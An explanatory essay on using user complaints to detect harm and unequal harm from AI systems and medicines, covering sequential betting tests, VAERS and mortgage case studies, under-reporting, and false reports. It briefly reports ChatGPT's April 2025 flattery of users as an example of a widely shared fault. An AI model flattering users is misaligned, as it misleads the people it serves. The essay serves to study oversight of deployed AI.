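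When they applied this rule to 15 new drugs with many reports, it produced 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions suggests that the rule finds real reactions, but the figures don't show how many it missed. Researchers still use the rule. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which studies antibiotics in a Japanese database, adds a correction for testing many pairs of drugs and reactions at once.

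The PRR depends heavily on what else people complain about. If Assistant A runs slowly for a week and 800 more users complain about delays, its 20 complaints about wrong doses become 2% of 1,000 complaints. The PRR drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although the same 20 people got a wrong dose. The PRR would also be 1 if every assistant were equally bad at doses. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of cancer drugs that relies mainly on a closely related ratio, therefore presents its results as hypotheses, not measures of absolute risk.

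An office could also use the PRR to compare groups of users. It might find that 30% of complaints in Spanish are about doses, compared with 10% in English. Spanish-language users may get more wrong doses, or they may only complain less about everything else. To tell which, the office needs to know how many people in each group use the chatbot.

### Comparing a group with its share of users

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) assume that the administrator knows the make-up of the reference population, meaning the people who used the system or applied to it. An early version of the paper calls its collection of reports an "incident database", but all the reports concern one system, unlike those in the catalogues of AI incidents.

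The method measures a group's over-representation by dividing its share of the reports by its share of the reference population. If Spanish-language users are 10% of users and send 25% of reports, their over-representation is 2.5. The administrator chooses a threshold, β, and tests whether the group's over-representation exceeds it.

Over-representation by itself does not establish unequal harm, because a group may send more reports simply by being readier to complain. The derivation separates the two causes. Dividing the group's share of reports by its share of users gives the same result as dividing its reports per user by the average:

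over-representation = group's reports per user / average reports per user

Reports per user are harms per user multiplied by reports per harm. Substituting this above and below the line gives

over-representation = relative risk × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

Relative risk is how often the group comes to harm, divided by how often the whole population does. Now suppose that the group's reports per harm are at most b times the average. If its over-representation is at least β, then

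relative risk ≥ β / b

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. A group that exceeds the threshold therefore has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members come to harm at least 40% more often than average. The administrator needs to know only how far the share of harmed people who complain could differ between the group and the average, not the share itself.

The number of reports per harm includes mistaken reports. If 100 people in a group get a wrong dose and ten of them report it, the group has 0.10 reports per harm. If five people in the group who got a correct dose also report a wrong one, the figure rises to 0.15. The limit b therefore has to allow for groups that make more mistaken reports as well as for groups that report harm more readily.

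The bound works in only one direction. A group that comes to harm three times as often as average, but sends a third as many reports per harm, has an over-representation of 1, so the test doesn't flag it. A fault that affects everybody equally also leaves no group over-represented, so GPT-4o's flattery might have produced thousands of reports without triggering the test. And a group that makes up more than half of all users can't be over-represented by a factor of 2, because it would have to send more than 100% of the reports.

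Dai, Gradu and colleagues also derive a bound on the share of a group that came to harm, which requires stronger assumptions. The administrator has to estimate how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate for the whole population:

share harmed ≥ (β − multiple for unharmed members) / (multiple for harmed members − multiple for unharmed members)

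In the paper's example, β is 1.5, unharmed members report at the average rate, and harmed members report at twice that rate. At least half the group must then have been harmed, because an even split between the two rates averages 1.5. But if harmed members reported at 11 times the average rate, the lower bound would fall from 50% to 5%. A multiple of 11 is quite possible for people with a real grievance when very few of a chatbot's users complain at all.

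### Checking after every report

An office would do better to check after every report, and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, than to wait for 1,000 reports and then run an ordinary statistical test. If the group was getting wrong doses, its members would keep getting them while the office waited.

Ordinary tests don't allow repeated checking because, as *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) explains, they are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. If a test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, that risk applies to a single check. The group's share of reports varies by chance, and each further check is another opportunity for it to cross the test's threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and if the office kept checking forever, it would eventually get one.

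Sequential tests, such as the one PuLSE uses, avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes the evidence in these tests as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the group's over-representation is no higher than β.

Take a group that is 10% of users, with β set at 2. If the hypothesis is true, at most 20% of reports come from the group. The gambler starts with $1 and bets before each report arrives:

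- if the report comes from the group, her money is multiplied by 1 + stake × (1 − 0.2)
- if it comes from anyone else, her money is multiplied by 1 − stake × 0.2

With a stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.4, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so she breaks even on average. If 40% come from the group, her money typically grows by about 7% per report and reaches $10 after about 32 reports.

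Reaching $10 is strong evidence against the hypothesis because it would rarely happen if the hypothesis were true. The game would then be fair, and a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 cannot end with more than $1 on average. If she planned to stop at $10 and had more than a 10% chance of getting there, her average would be more than $1. Her chance of ever reaching $10 is therefore at most 10%, however often the office checks her money. Jean Ville published the general result, Ville's inequality, in 1939. According to *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), it makes the test valid for any betting strategy, as long as the gambler sets each stake before she sees the outcome.

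A good strategy still matters, because a gambler who never stakes anything will never raise an alarm, true or false. Dai, Gradu and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after every report, raising it when the group keeps appearing more often than the hypothesis allows.

They run one such game for each group, and the groups share the permitted risk of a false alarm, as PuLSE's topics do. If the office accepts a 10% risk of any false alarm among 29 groups, each gambler must turn $1 into $290. With 115 groups, she needs $1,150. Reaching $1,150 takes only about three times as long as reaching $10, because her money compounds.

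The paper compares the betting test with two simpler tests that count a group's reports and raise an alarm when the total exceeds the permitted number by some margin. The cautious version uses a margin wide enough for a group of any size. The approximate version uses a narrower margin for small groups and is faster, but its guarantee strictly holds only with very many reports.

### Myocarditis in young men

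To see whether the method would have worked on real reports, Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran the tests on COVID-19 vaccine reports in VAERS that mentioned myocarditis, in the order the reports had arrived. The 29 groups were defined by age, sex or both. The researchers allowed a 10% risk of at least one false alarm.

The betting test flagged two groups of young men and boys in the spring of 2021:

| β | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
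|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

The delay for the boys is unsurprising, since the vaccine became available to 12- to 15-year-olds only in May. With β at 2, the approximate test flagged the men on February 22, after 34 reports, and the cautious test flagged them on March 28, after 69. The 2022 analysis by Oster and colleagues, which helped confirm the pattern, used VAERS reports up to August 2021.

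The order of the reports made some difference. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times and kept β at 2, the approximate test flagged a group within 100 reports in every shuffle. The betting test did so in about 80 shuffles and the cautious test in about 20.

The researchers took the reference population from CDC vaccination figures, which were broken down by age and by sex but not by both together. They estimated the share of each combined group by multiplying. For example, if 15% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 47% were male, they would estimate that men aged 18 to 29 made up about 7%. This estimate is wrong if the sex ratio among vaccinated people varies with age. If young men were less willing than young women to be vaccinated, their true share was below 7% and they were more over-represented than the calculation showed, so the error would only have delayed the alarm.

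A flag did not establish that the vaccine caused the myocarditis. The experiment counted any myocarditis after vaccination as harm, and young men are more prone to the condition even without a vaccine. They would therefore have been somewhat over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine had caused none of the cases, so monitors would still have had to check the background rate.

The researchers also knew which illness to look for. They suggest that doctors' published cases could have prompted an analyst to focus on myocarditis early in 2021. The test could then have shown which people the illness affected most, but somebody had to notice the illness first. The study is still useful evidence that the method can work quickly on real reports when the disparity is large and good population figures exist.

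### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second, harder experiment used public data on mortgage applications. Journalists at The Markup, an American news outlet, had used the same data to find large racial disparities in mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have exposed these disparities. They divided applicants for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused the loan even though the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

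No applicants had actually filed such complaints, so the researchers simulated them. Only rejected applicants could report, and the researchers tried three patterns:

- In the favourable pattern, people with healthy finances reported 90% of the time and those with the worst finances 10% of the time.
- In the neutral pattern, everyone whom a lender had rejected reported.
- In the unfavourable pattern, only 10% of people with healthy finances reported, compared with 90% of those with the worst.

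The researchers ran each test on 100 random orderings of the reports. This table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's average relative risk in brackets:

| β | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
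| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test about 26 times slower under the favourable pattern and 11 times slower under the unfavourable one. A higher threshold leaves a smaller gap between what the hypothesis allows and what the reports show, so each bet wins less on average. In one of the 100 favourable runs at 1.8, the betting test had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The cautious test raised no alarm in any of those 100 runs.

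Unfavourable reporting produced faster alarms, but the groups flagged had a lower relative risk. A fast alarm therefore doesn't show that a test is working well. If many people complain about refusals that their finances explain, a group with poor finances can quickly become over-represented among the complaints.

In the simulation, the researchers could also calculate the true differences in reporting, which a real administrator would not know. The group with the most reports per harm had 1.4 times the average under the favourable pattern, 2.3 times under the neutral one and 2.7 times under the unfavourable one. With β at 1.6, the formula guarantees a relative risk of 1.14 in the first case but only 0.70 and 0.59 in the others. The groups that the betting test flagged had a higher average relative risk, of at least 1.71. This encouraging result depends on the data, because lenders probably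 refused these groups more often whatever their finances, so even complaints from people with weak finances pointed to the right groups.

Under the unfavourable pattern, with β at 1.6, the approximate test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, compared with 1,688 for the betting test. But the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, meaning that lenders had refused their financially healthy members barely more often than average. With β at 1.4 and 1.8, the average relative risks were higher, at 1.47 and 1.58, which suggests that the test's results were erratic.

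Small groups may be part of the reason. The study included groups as small as 0.1% of applicants, and the approximate test could start raising alarms after 50 reports. By its formula, two reports from such a group among the first 50 would trigger an alarm. If the group were sending exactly the permitted share of reports, this would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. That is too often, because a 10% risk of a false alarm spread over 115 groups allows less than 0.1% for each.

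The more reliable tests, by contrast, take longer to detect small groups. Suppose that β is 1.5 and two groups are each over-represented by a factor of 2. If the office watches only one of them and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm, a gambler with the best fixed stake needs about 255 reports if the group is 10% of users and about 3,000 if it is 1%. Members of a small minority may therefore wait much longer for an alarm, even when their relative risk is just as high.

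Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly, since the same reports can validly be tested again at a higher threshold. An office that gets an alarm at 1.2 after 600 reports can investigate at once, then check over the following months whether the group also passes 1.4 and 1.6.

### When the number of users is a guess

Spanish-language users sent 25% of the 400 complaints about the office's chatbot. Suppose they are 10% of users, and that there are enough reports to rule out chance. Their over-representation is then 25/10 = 2.5. If they send at most twice as many reports per harm as the average user, b is 2 and their relative risk is at least 2.5/2 = 1.25, which means they get wrong doses at least 25% more often than average.

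Suppose the 10% came from a small survey and the true share might be 20%. Over-representation would then be only 1.25, and the bound would fall to 1.25/2 = 0.625. With a bound below 1, Spanish-language users could be getting wrong doses more often than average, equally often or less often. We can no longer infer unequal harm once their share of users exceeds 12.5%. An outsider estimating that share from surveys will often be unable to rule out an error of 2.5 percentage points.

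Dai, Gradu and colleagues say that standard techniques can handle noisy estimates of the population and changes over time. This is true when the office has data with a known margin of error, as it might for vaccinations, but those techniques don't help when the developer publishes no breakdown of its users by language.

Even an exact count of users may be the wrong figure to compare reports against. Most people receive a vaccine a few times at most, but one person may use a chatbot once a month and another fifty times a day. If Spanish-language users are 10% of users but have 30% of the conversations about medicine, their 25% of reports is less than their share of those conversations. They could get more wrong doses per person simply because they ask more questions. The office would need to decide whether to measure harm per person or per conversation, then obtain the matching figures.

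### Why reports cannot reveal b

With perfect usage figures, the office would still have to choose b. In both of the following cases, the chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 write in Spanish and 10,000 get a wrong dose:

| | Unequal harm | Equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-language users who get a wrong dose | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Other users who get a wrong dose | 7,500 | 9,000 |
| Share of the affected Spanish-language users who complain | 4% | 10% |
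| Share of the other affected users who complain | 4% | 3.3% |
| Complaints from Spanish-language users | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints from other users | 300 | 300 |

The office receives the same 400 complaints in both cases. In the first, Spanish-language users have a relative risk of 2.5. In the second, their relative risk is 1, and they send 2.5 times as many reports per harm as the average user. More complaints would not help the office distinguish the two cases, because the proportions would stay the same. If the office had assumed that b was 2, it would have reached a false conclusion in the second case.

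The statistical guarantee does not prevent this mistake. The 10% limit on false alarms applies only to whether a group is over-represented among reports, and in both cases it is. Whether that reflects harm depends entirely on b, which can also change. A Spanish-language news story that told viewers where to complain could raise b within a week.

Evidence about b has to come from other sources. In the AIR proposal, Dai and colleagues suggest that an administrator could verify a selection of reports. That would identify mistaken complaints but not the people who didn't complain. To count them, the office could survey a random sample of users in each group, check the doses they had received and ask whether they had complained.

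The problem is much smaller when reporters don't know which group they belong to. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that a group need not be demographic and could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. Patients rarely know whether their batch differs from anyone else's, so they have little reason to report more or less readily, and b is probably close to 1.

Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 was a similar case, because users could not see which server had answered them. If the 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that it first affected had accounted for 10% of the complaints, they would have been over-represented by a factor of 12.5, far too much to explain by differences in willingness to complain. Anthropic had the records to make that comparison, but an outsider with the same complaints could not have sorted them by server.

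## Who reports, who stays silent, and who distorts the count

To infer from complaints that some groups are harmed more than others, one has to assume a limit on how much the groups differ in their readiness to complain. Researchers have measured such differences, and the amount of harm that goes unreported, for medicines and city services. Much less is known about the people who complain about AI.

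### How much goes unreported

*Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of the share of adverse drug reactions that never reach a reporting system. The review collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%.

That range makes it risky to estimate total cases from the number of reports. Suppose a regulator has 60 confirmed reports of a reaction. If 94% of cases go unreported, about 1,000 people have had it. If the figure is 82%, the total is about 330, and if it is 98%, the total is 3,000.

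Severity increases reporting less than one might expect. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Over six years, the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so a figure from one place may be badly wrong for another.

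Some people don't report because they don't know how, which *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found was true of about a third of health professionals. Reporting can also increase quickly. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) found that reports of drug reactions in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, an increase that probably reflects more reporting rather than more dangerous medicines.

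None of these percentages applies directly to chatbots. Most describe reporting by health professionals, who can examine a patient and are trained to recognise a reaction. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out, so the unreported share could be even higher.

### What repeated reports reveal

New York's 311 service takes residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood may report few fallen trees because few fell or because few residents reported them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish these explanations without a separate count of fallen trees.

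The method uses repeat reports. The first call about a tree establishes that it is down. Further calls before an inspector arrives show how readily people in that area report a tree that is certainly there:

reporting rate = repeat reports / total days between first report and inspection

If people call independently and at a steady average rate, the average wait for the next call is the same whether or not somebody has already called. The city can therefore use the wait between the first and second calls to estimate the wait before the first, which it can't observe.

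Suppose two neighbourhoods each report 100 fallen trees, and an inspector reaches every tree ten days after the first report. The trees in each neighbourhood then wait a total of 1,000 days. The first neighbourhood sends 200 repeat reports in that time, or 0.2 per tree per day, so the average wait for a report is five days. The second sends 50, or 0.05 per tree per day, so the average wait is 20 days. If neighbours clear away a tree ten days after it falls, the chance that nobody has reported it by then is about 14% in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second. The second neighbourhood therefore probably had more fallen trees, although both reported 100.

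Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. The requests that led to an inspection concerned 98,994 separate incidents, averaging 1.41 reports each. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Queens had the longer delay even though it had sent about six times as many requests, so the totals alone could be misleading about how quickly residents report.

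Liu and colleagues checked their predictions using Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, which gave many incidents a known starting time. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. Across the groups, the correlation between average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20, so the method is much better at predicting average delays than the delay for a single tree. Actual delays were slightly shorter than predicted, probably because there was so much damage and the city had asked people to report it.

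*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses reports from neighbouring areas, instead of repeat reports, to detect under-reporting. If no one in an area reports flooding after a storm but people in every surrounding area do, its streets probably flooded too. From reports after three storms, the paper estimates that white residents' average reporting rate was 24% higher than Black residents', 18% higher than Hispanic residents' and 12% higher than Asian residents'.

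The model's predictions of later flood reports barely improved when reporting rates could vary between areas, so that test is only weak evidence for these gaps. But Liu and colleagues used a different method to study a different kind of incident, and they also found higher reporting rates in neighbourhoods with more white residents, higher incomes and more college graduates.

Gaps of this size would fit within the limit of b = 1.25 in the earlier example of bounding unequal harm. Estimated rates varied far more between small areas, from about 10% to 90%. A value of b that is safe for comparing broad racial groups could therefore be much too low for comparing neighbourhoods.

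### Whether the method would work for AI

Liu and colleagues say their method works mainly for public problems that several people encounter independently. It does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment or food poisoning. Most chatbot errors are private in this sense. When a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose, nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody else can report the same event.

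However, users share a model version, so many of them can report the same fault, just as many people can report the same fallen tree. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method could also be applied to software bugs. Suppose a new version of an assistant misreads decimal points in both English and Korean, and the developer fixes each fault ten days after the first report of it. In that time, 40 more people report the English fault and five more report the Korean one. The average wait for a report is then six hours for the English fault and two days for the Korean one. The developer would learn that it takes about eight times as long to hear about faults in Korean, and could test Korean more thoroughly before the next release.

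The developer could not conclude that Korean speakers are less willing to complain, because the English fault may affect eight times as many people. The New York estimates have the same limitation. Population density was among the factors most strongly associated with reporting rates, since more people pass a fallen tree on a busy street. To estimate willingness, the developer would have to divide the reports of each fault by the number of people affected, which it could perhaps get from its logs.

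Someone also has to decide which reports concern the same fault. New York's inspectors do this when they visit a tree, but two similar accounts of odd answers from a model may have different causes. The reports must be independent too, so Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls from the same person. It is harder for a developer to remove complaints from people who reported a fault only because they had read someone else's post, but it could limit the calculation to reports made before the fault became widely known.

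### Whose complaints get heard

The best-studied complaints about AI come from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Faults in answers about coursework would probably show up there sooner than faults in answers about pensions or medicines during pregnancy, which would affect people who are less likely to post.

Users' experience also affects what they report. Dai, Garcia and colleagues studied 5,568 posts from people asking for help with ChatGPT. The share asking how to use it fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share saying it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Experienced users have firmer expectations, so they may complain about a fault that a newcomer would take for normal behaviour.

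Collecting reports in only one language can miss the people worst affected. Dai and colleagues describe a Mozilla project in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. The volunteers were not a random sample, but an office that took reports only in English would probably have missed much of the problem.

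Paying for a model probably affects complaints too, since subscribers are likely to use it more and have money at stake. A Reddit post seldom shows whether its writer pays. A developer could compare complaints with its subscription records and publish the result.

Social media also filters reports, because people mostly share what is new or provokes strong feelings. Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was ideal for sharing. It seemed to affect everyone, and people could easily produce a funny or alarming example. Some used prompts about a cartoon character called Pickle Rick. An assistant that recommends slightly too high a dose of a drug for people with kidney disease would be far more dangerous, but its answers would look unremarkable to almost everyone who saw a screenshot.

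Researchers can strengthen this filter without meaning to. The r/ChatGPT study excluded posts with fewer than two comments, which removes spam but also removes an account of a rare fault that nobody else recognised. The study also gave more weight to posts with more votes and comments when training its topic model. The weight was logarithmic, so a post with a combined score of 1,000 counted three times as much as one with a score of 10, rather than 100 times.

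The effort of reporting also affects which faults people report. Hardly anyone will fill in a ten-field form about a clumsy sentence. A thumbs-down button is easier to use, but it can't record that a dose was wrong only for children under two.

### When a growing service seems to fail more often

Growth in use can look like a rise in faults on Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service isn't working. In June 2026 its owner, Ookla, published an analysis of 3.72 million American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, covering January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026.

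Ookla counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" when a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

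Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025. Its quarterly total then rose from 48,589 in the third quarter of 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026). The median number of daily reports rose from 285 in July 2025 to 2,830 in March 2026.

Suppose Claude's median for the whole period was also 285, which is plausible because the months with almost no reports make up about 40% of the period and pull the median down. A day would then need more than 2,850 reports to count as a disruption. A typical day in March 2026, with 2,830, would nearly qualify. The rule is meant to identify exceptional days, but it flagged 39 of the quarter's 90 days for Claude.

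ChatGPT's threshold was much higher. If its median was about 1,500, it needed more than 15,000 reports in a day, over five times as many as Claude. So the fact that Claude passed its threshold on 39 days and ChatGPT on two doesn't show that Claude broke down 20 times as often.

Growth in use probably explains much of Claude's increase, but not necessarily all of it. Ookla also mentions new releases, strained capacity and limits on use, and doesn't attribute the increase to any one cause. Comparing each day's reports with the service's recent past can reduce the effect of growth. On April 15, 2026, Claude received 46,676 reports, more than 16 times its median day in March, so that day would stand out with or without this adjustment.

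Press coverage can omit these distinctions. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) published the figures under a headline about AI outages and described the median as a service's "normal daily volume". Claude's median includes months when hardly anyone reported anything, so it is not a normal daily volume for 2026.

The median number of daily reports about ChatGPT fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. Ookla takes this as a sign of better reliability, which is reasonable because OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so a shrinking audience can't explain the fall. But users may also have become less inclined to report small interruptions, and data on use would not separate the two explanations. Similarly, *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious drug reactions in the United States grew four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions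 between 1998 and 2005. Growth in prescriptions alone can't explain that increase, which could reflect more dangerous drugs, more willingness to report, or both.

Some people may also report the wrong service. According to Notebookcheck, Downdetector collected about 500 reports for Gemini during a September 2026 outage that affected ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, although Google had posted no outage notice. Gemini may have had a small, unannounced fault, or some people may have assumed every chatbot was down.

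### False reports and sincere campaigns

Some false reports are honest mistakes, but people may also send them deliberately to damage a company or get a rival's product ranked higher. A familiar example is review bombing, in which a crowd leaves hostile reviews of a product within a short time. Dai and colleagues regard it as a serious concern for AI reporting.

A few false reports may be enough to make a statistical rule give the wrong result. Suppose each of five health assistants has 60 complaints, including six about wrong doses. A dishonest competitor then sends eight invented reports of wrong doses from Assistant A. Wrong doses now make up 14 of A's 68 complaints, or 20.6%, compared with 10% for the others. With 14 cases, a proportional reporting ratio of 2.06, and a chi-squared of about 5.5, A meets all three conditions of the rule that Evans and colleagues used for drugs, so the office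 would have a false signal.

Language models make fabricated reports easy to produce. *Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents* warns that malicious people can use generative AI to write large numbers of unreliable online reviews with very little effort. An office could once look for copied wording, but a model can write 500 differently worded accounts of the same invented error. Asking for a link to the conversation, as the student pilot with ChatGPT did, makes fabrication harder because the sender needs a real exchange in which the model made the error. However, someone can still steer a model into the error on purpose.

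Companies can distort the record too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. An AI developer with a legal duty to report could describe a dangerous answer as a formatting problem. The number of reports would be correct, but an analyst who grouped them by subject would miss the danger.

Sincere campaigns are harder to deal with because they can look like fake ones. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, people posted hundreds of objections on the ChatGPT subreddit within a week. A filter that removed sudden bursts of similar messages would probably have removed many of these, even though the writers had lost a model they wanted.

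How an office should count a campaign depends on what it wants to know. If 500 people send the same paragraph asking for GPT-4o back, that is good evidence that at least 500 people want it back. The office shouldn't also count the messages as 500 separate observations that GPT-5 gives worse answers, because many senders may be repeating what the organisers told them. To estimate faults, it could ask each sender for one conversation in which the new model failed, and count only those conversations.

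### Correcting the count

Checking a random sample is the most direct remedy for false and mistaken reports. Suppose an office has 400 complaints, checks 50 at random and finds 35 genuine. It can estimate that 70% of the 400, or 280, are genuine, with a likely range of about 230 to 330. This works well for complaints about medicine doses, which a pharmacist can look up, and less well for complaints that a model has become cold.

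To learn about people who never reported, the office has to look for them, which is called active surveillance in medicine. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured under-reporting for two eye medicines. It compared the number of reactions people reported on their own per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used.

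A chatbot developer could do the same by asking a random sample of users about their last conversation and checking the answers they received. If it found 20 wrong doses per 10,000 conversations and its report button had brought in one per 10,000, users would be reporting about one in 20 wrong doses. Repeating this in each language would give an estimate of b.

Random prompting requires a large sample when errors are rare. If 1% of answers about medicine are wrong, the developer has to check about 20,000 answers in each language to find 200 errors. Many people will also ignore the prompt. If only 30% respond, and those with a grievance respond more often, some of the original bias remains. But the developer at least knows how many people it asked, and it has no equivalent number for unprompted complaints.

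A less expensive correction is to weight complaints by group. Suppose half of an assistant's users are women, but women send only 20 of 100 complaints. Six of the women's complaints (30%) and eight of the men's (10%) concern medicine, so medicine makes up 14% of all complaints. If the office gives each sex equal weight, the figure rises to 20%, which better reflects what users of both sexes complain about. This method assumes that the women who complained resemble the women who didn't, and it can't correct for a group that sent no complaints.

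Weighting the reports to match the users would also be a mistake in a test for unequal harm. The test is meant to find groups that send more than their share of reports, and weighting gives every group exactly its share.

An office can look harder for problems where few people report, rather than adjusting the reports. Liu and colleagues write that New York's parks department was considering more inspections in neighbourhoods with low reporting rates. For AI, testers would question a model in the languages and on the subjects that produce few complaints relative to their number of users.

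The remaining option is to pay people for good reports. *Data Reliability Scoring (2025)* explains that reward schemes depend on whether the payer can find out the truth. If the office can, it can pay for reports that turn out to be right, which probably works for reports about medicine doses but draws reporters towards faults that are easy to check. If it can't, it can use peer prediction, which in its simplest form pays people when their reports agree with other people's. Peer prediction is hard to apply to chatbots because there is often no second witness, and someone who finds a rare fault may be the only person to report it.

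Payment also has to outweigh whatever a reporter gains by lying. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) writes a participant's expected benefit as

benefit = reward − penalty − cost of effort + outside gain

Suppose an honest report has an expected reward of $1.00, a penalty of $0.20 and an effort cost of $0.10, for a net gain of $0.70. A false report takes no effort but has a reward of $0.40 and a penalty of $0.60, for a net loss of $0.20. An ordinary user does better by being honest. But if a competitor pays $1 for each false report, lying gains $0.80, which is more than honesty does, and the scheme fails. The paper's basic analysis assumes no outside gains, so it does not cover an organised campaign.

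In an extended abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, Dai and colleagues treat rewards and statistics as parts of one problem. An administrator has to encourage useful reports, then draw conclusions from them even though they are not a random sample and may influence one another. Dai and colleagues propose a broad model of how users and a reporting mechanism interact, with some simplified examples, but describe it as work in progress. In their proposal for AIR mechanisms, they say that how people would behave is partly an empirical question, which can be answered only by studying a mechanism in use.

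## Who controls the reports, and whether they lead to action

Honest reports from every group of users may still change nothing, because whoever runs the reporting mechanism may ignore the results. Dai and colleagues think that people affected by an AI system deserve more than a form to fill in, and part of their argument is about democracy.

### The argument from democracy

Research on "democratic" AI is mostly about how the public might shape a model before its release. For example, a developer might have 500 people vote on whether a health assistant should give exact doses for children. Dai and colleagues compare this to an election and point out that elections are only one part of democracy.

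Their argument starts from the consent of the governed, the idea that a government may rule only if the people accept its rule. Drawing on John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, they hold that this consent must last as long as the government does, so citizens need ways to object to what the government is doing now, and their objections must be able to affect what it does next.

By analogy, the public needs a way to object to an AI system after its release. The 500 voters may have approved giving exact doses without realising that the assistant would do so even when a parent hadn't mentioned the child's weight. Parents would discover this only after the vote. Dai and colleagues add that people should be able to object collectively, which is another reason to combine reports.

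The comparison between users and citizens is weak for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, because they can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in a few minutes, whereas leaving a country is slow and expensive. It is stronger for a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe, or a loan applicant whose bank uses an algorithm, because neither of them chose the system. And a parent who doesn't know that an assistant gets doses wrong has no reason to switch.

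A larger gap in the analogy is that people who report a fault cannot withdraw a model the way citizens can vote out a government. Dai and colleagues describe consent as revocable, yet in their proposal the administrator still decides which results call for action. The public can therefore voice concerns through reports but has no power to refuse. A law requiring developers to suspend a feature after a particular finding would come closer to consent.

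A complaint channel might even strengthen the company it is supposed to check, because the company could answer its critics by pointing to the thousands of reports it has read, while changing nothing. In *FAIRFARE*, a study of rideshare pay, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about companies that choose what data to publish. They use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that obscures the question of who holds power. A reporting form can also narrow what people object to. If the only question on it is which answer was wrong, a nurse who thinks her hospital shouldn't use the software at all has nowhere to write that.

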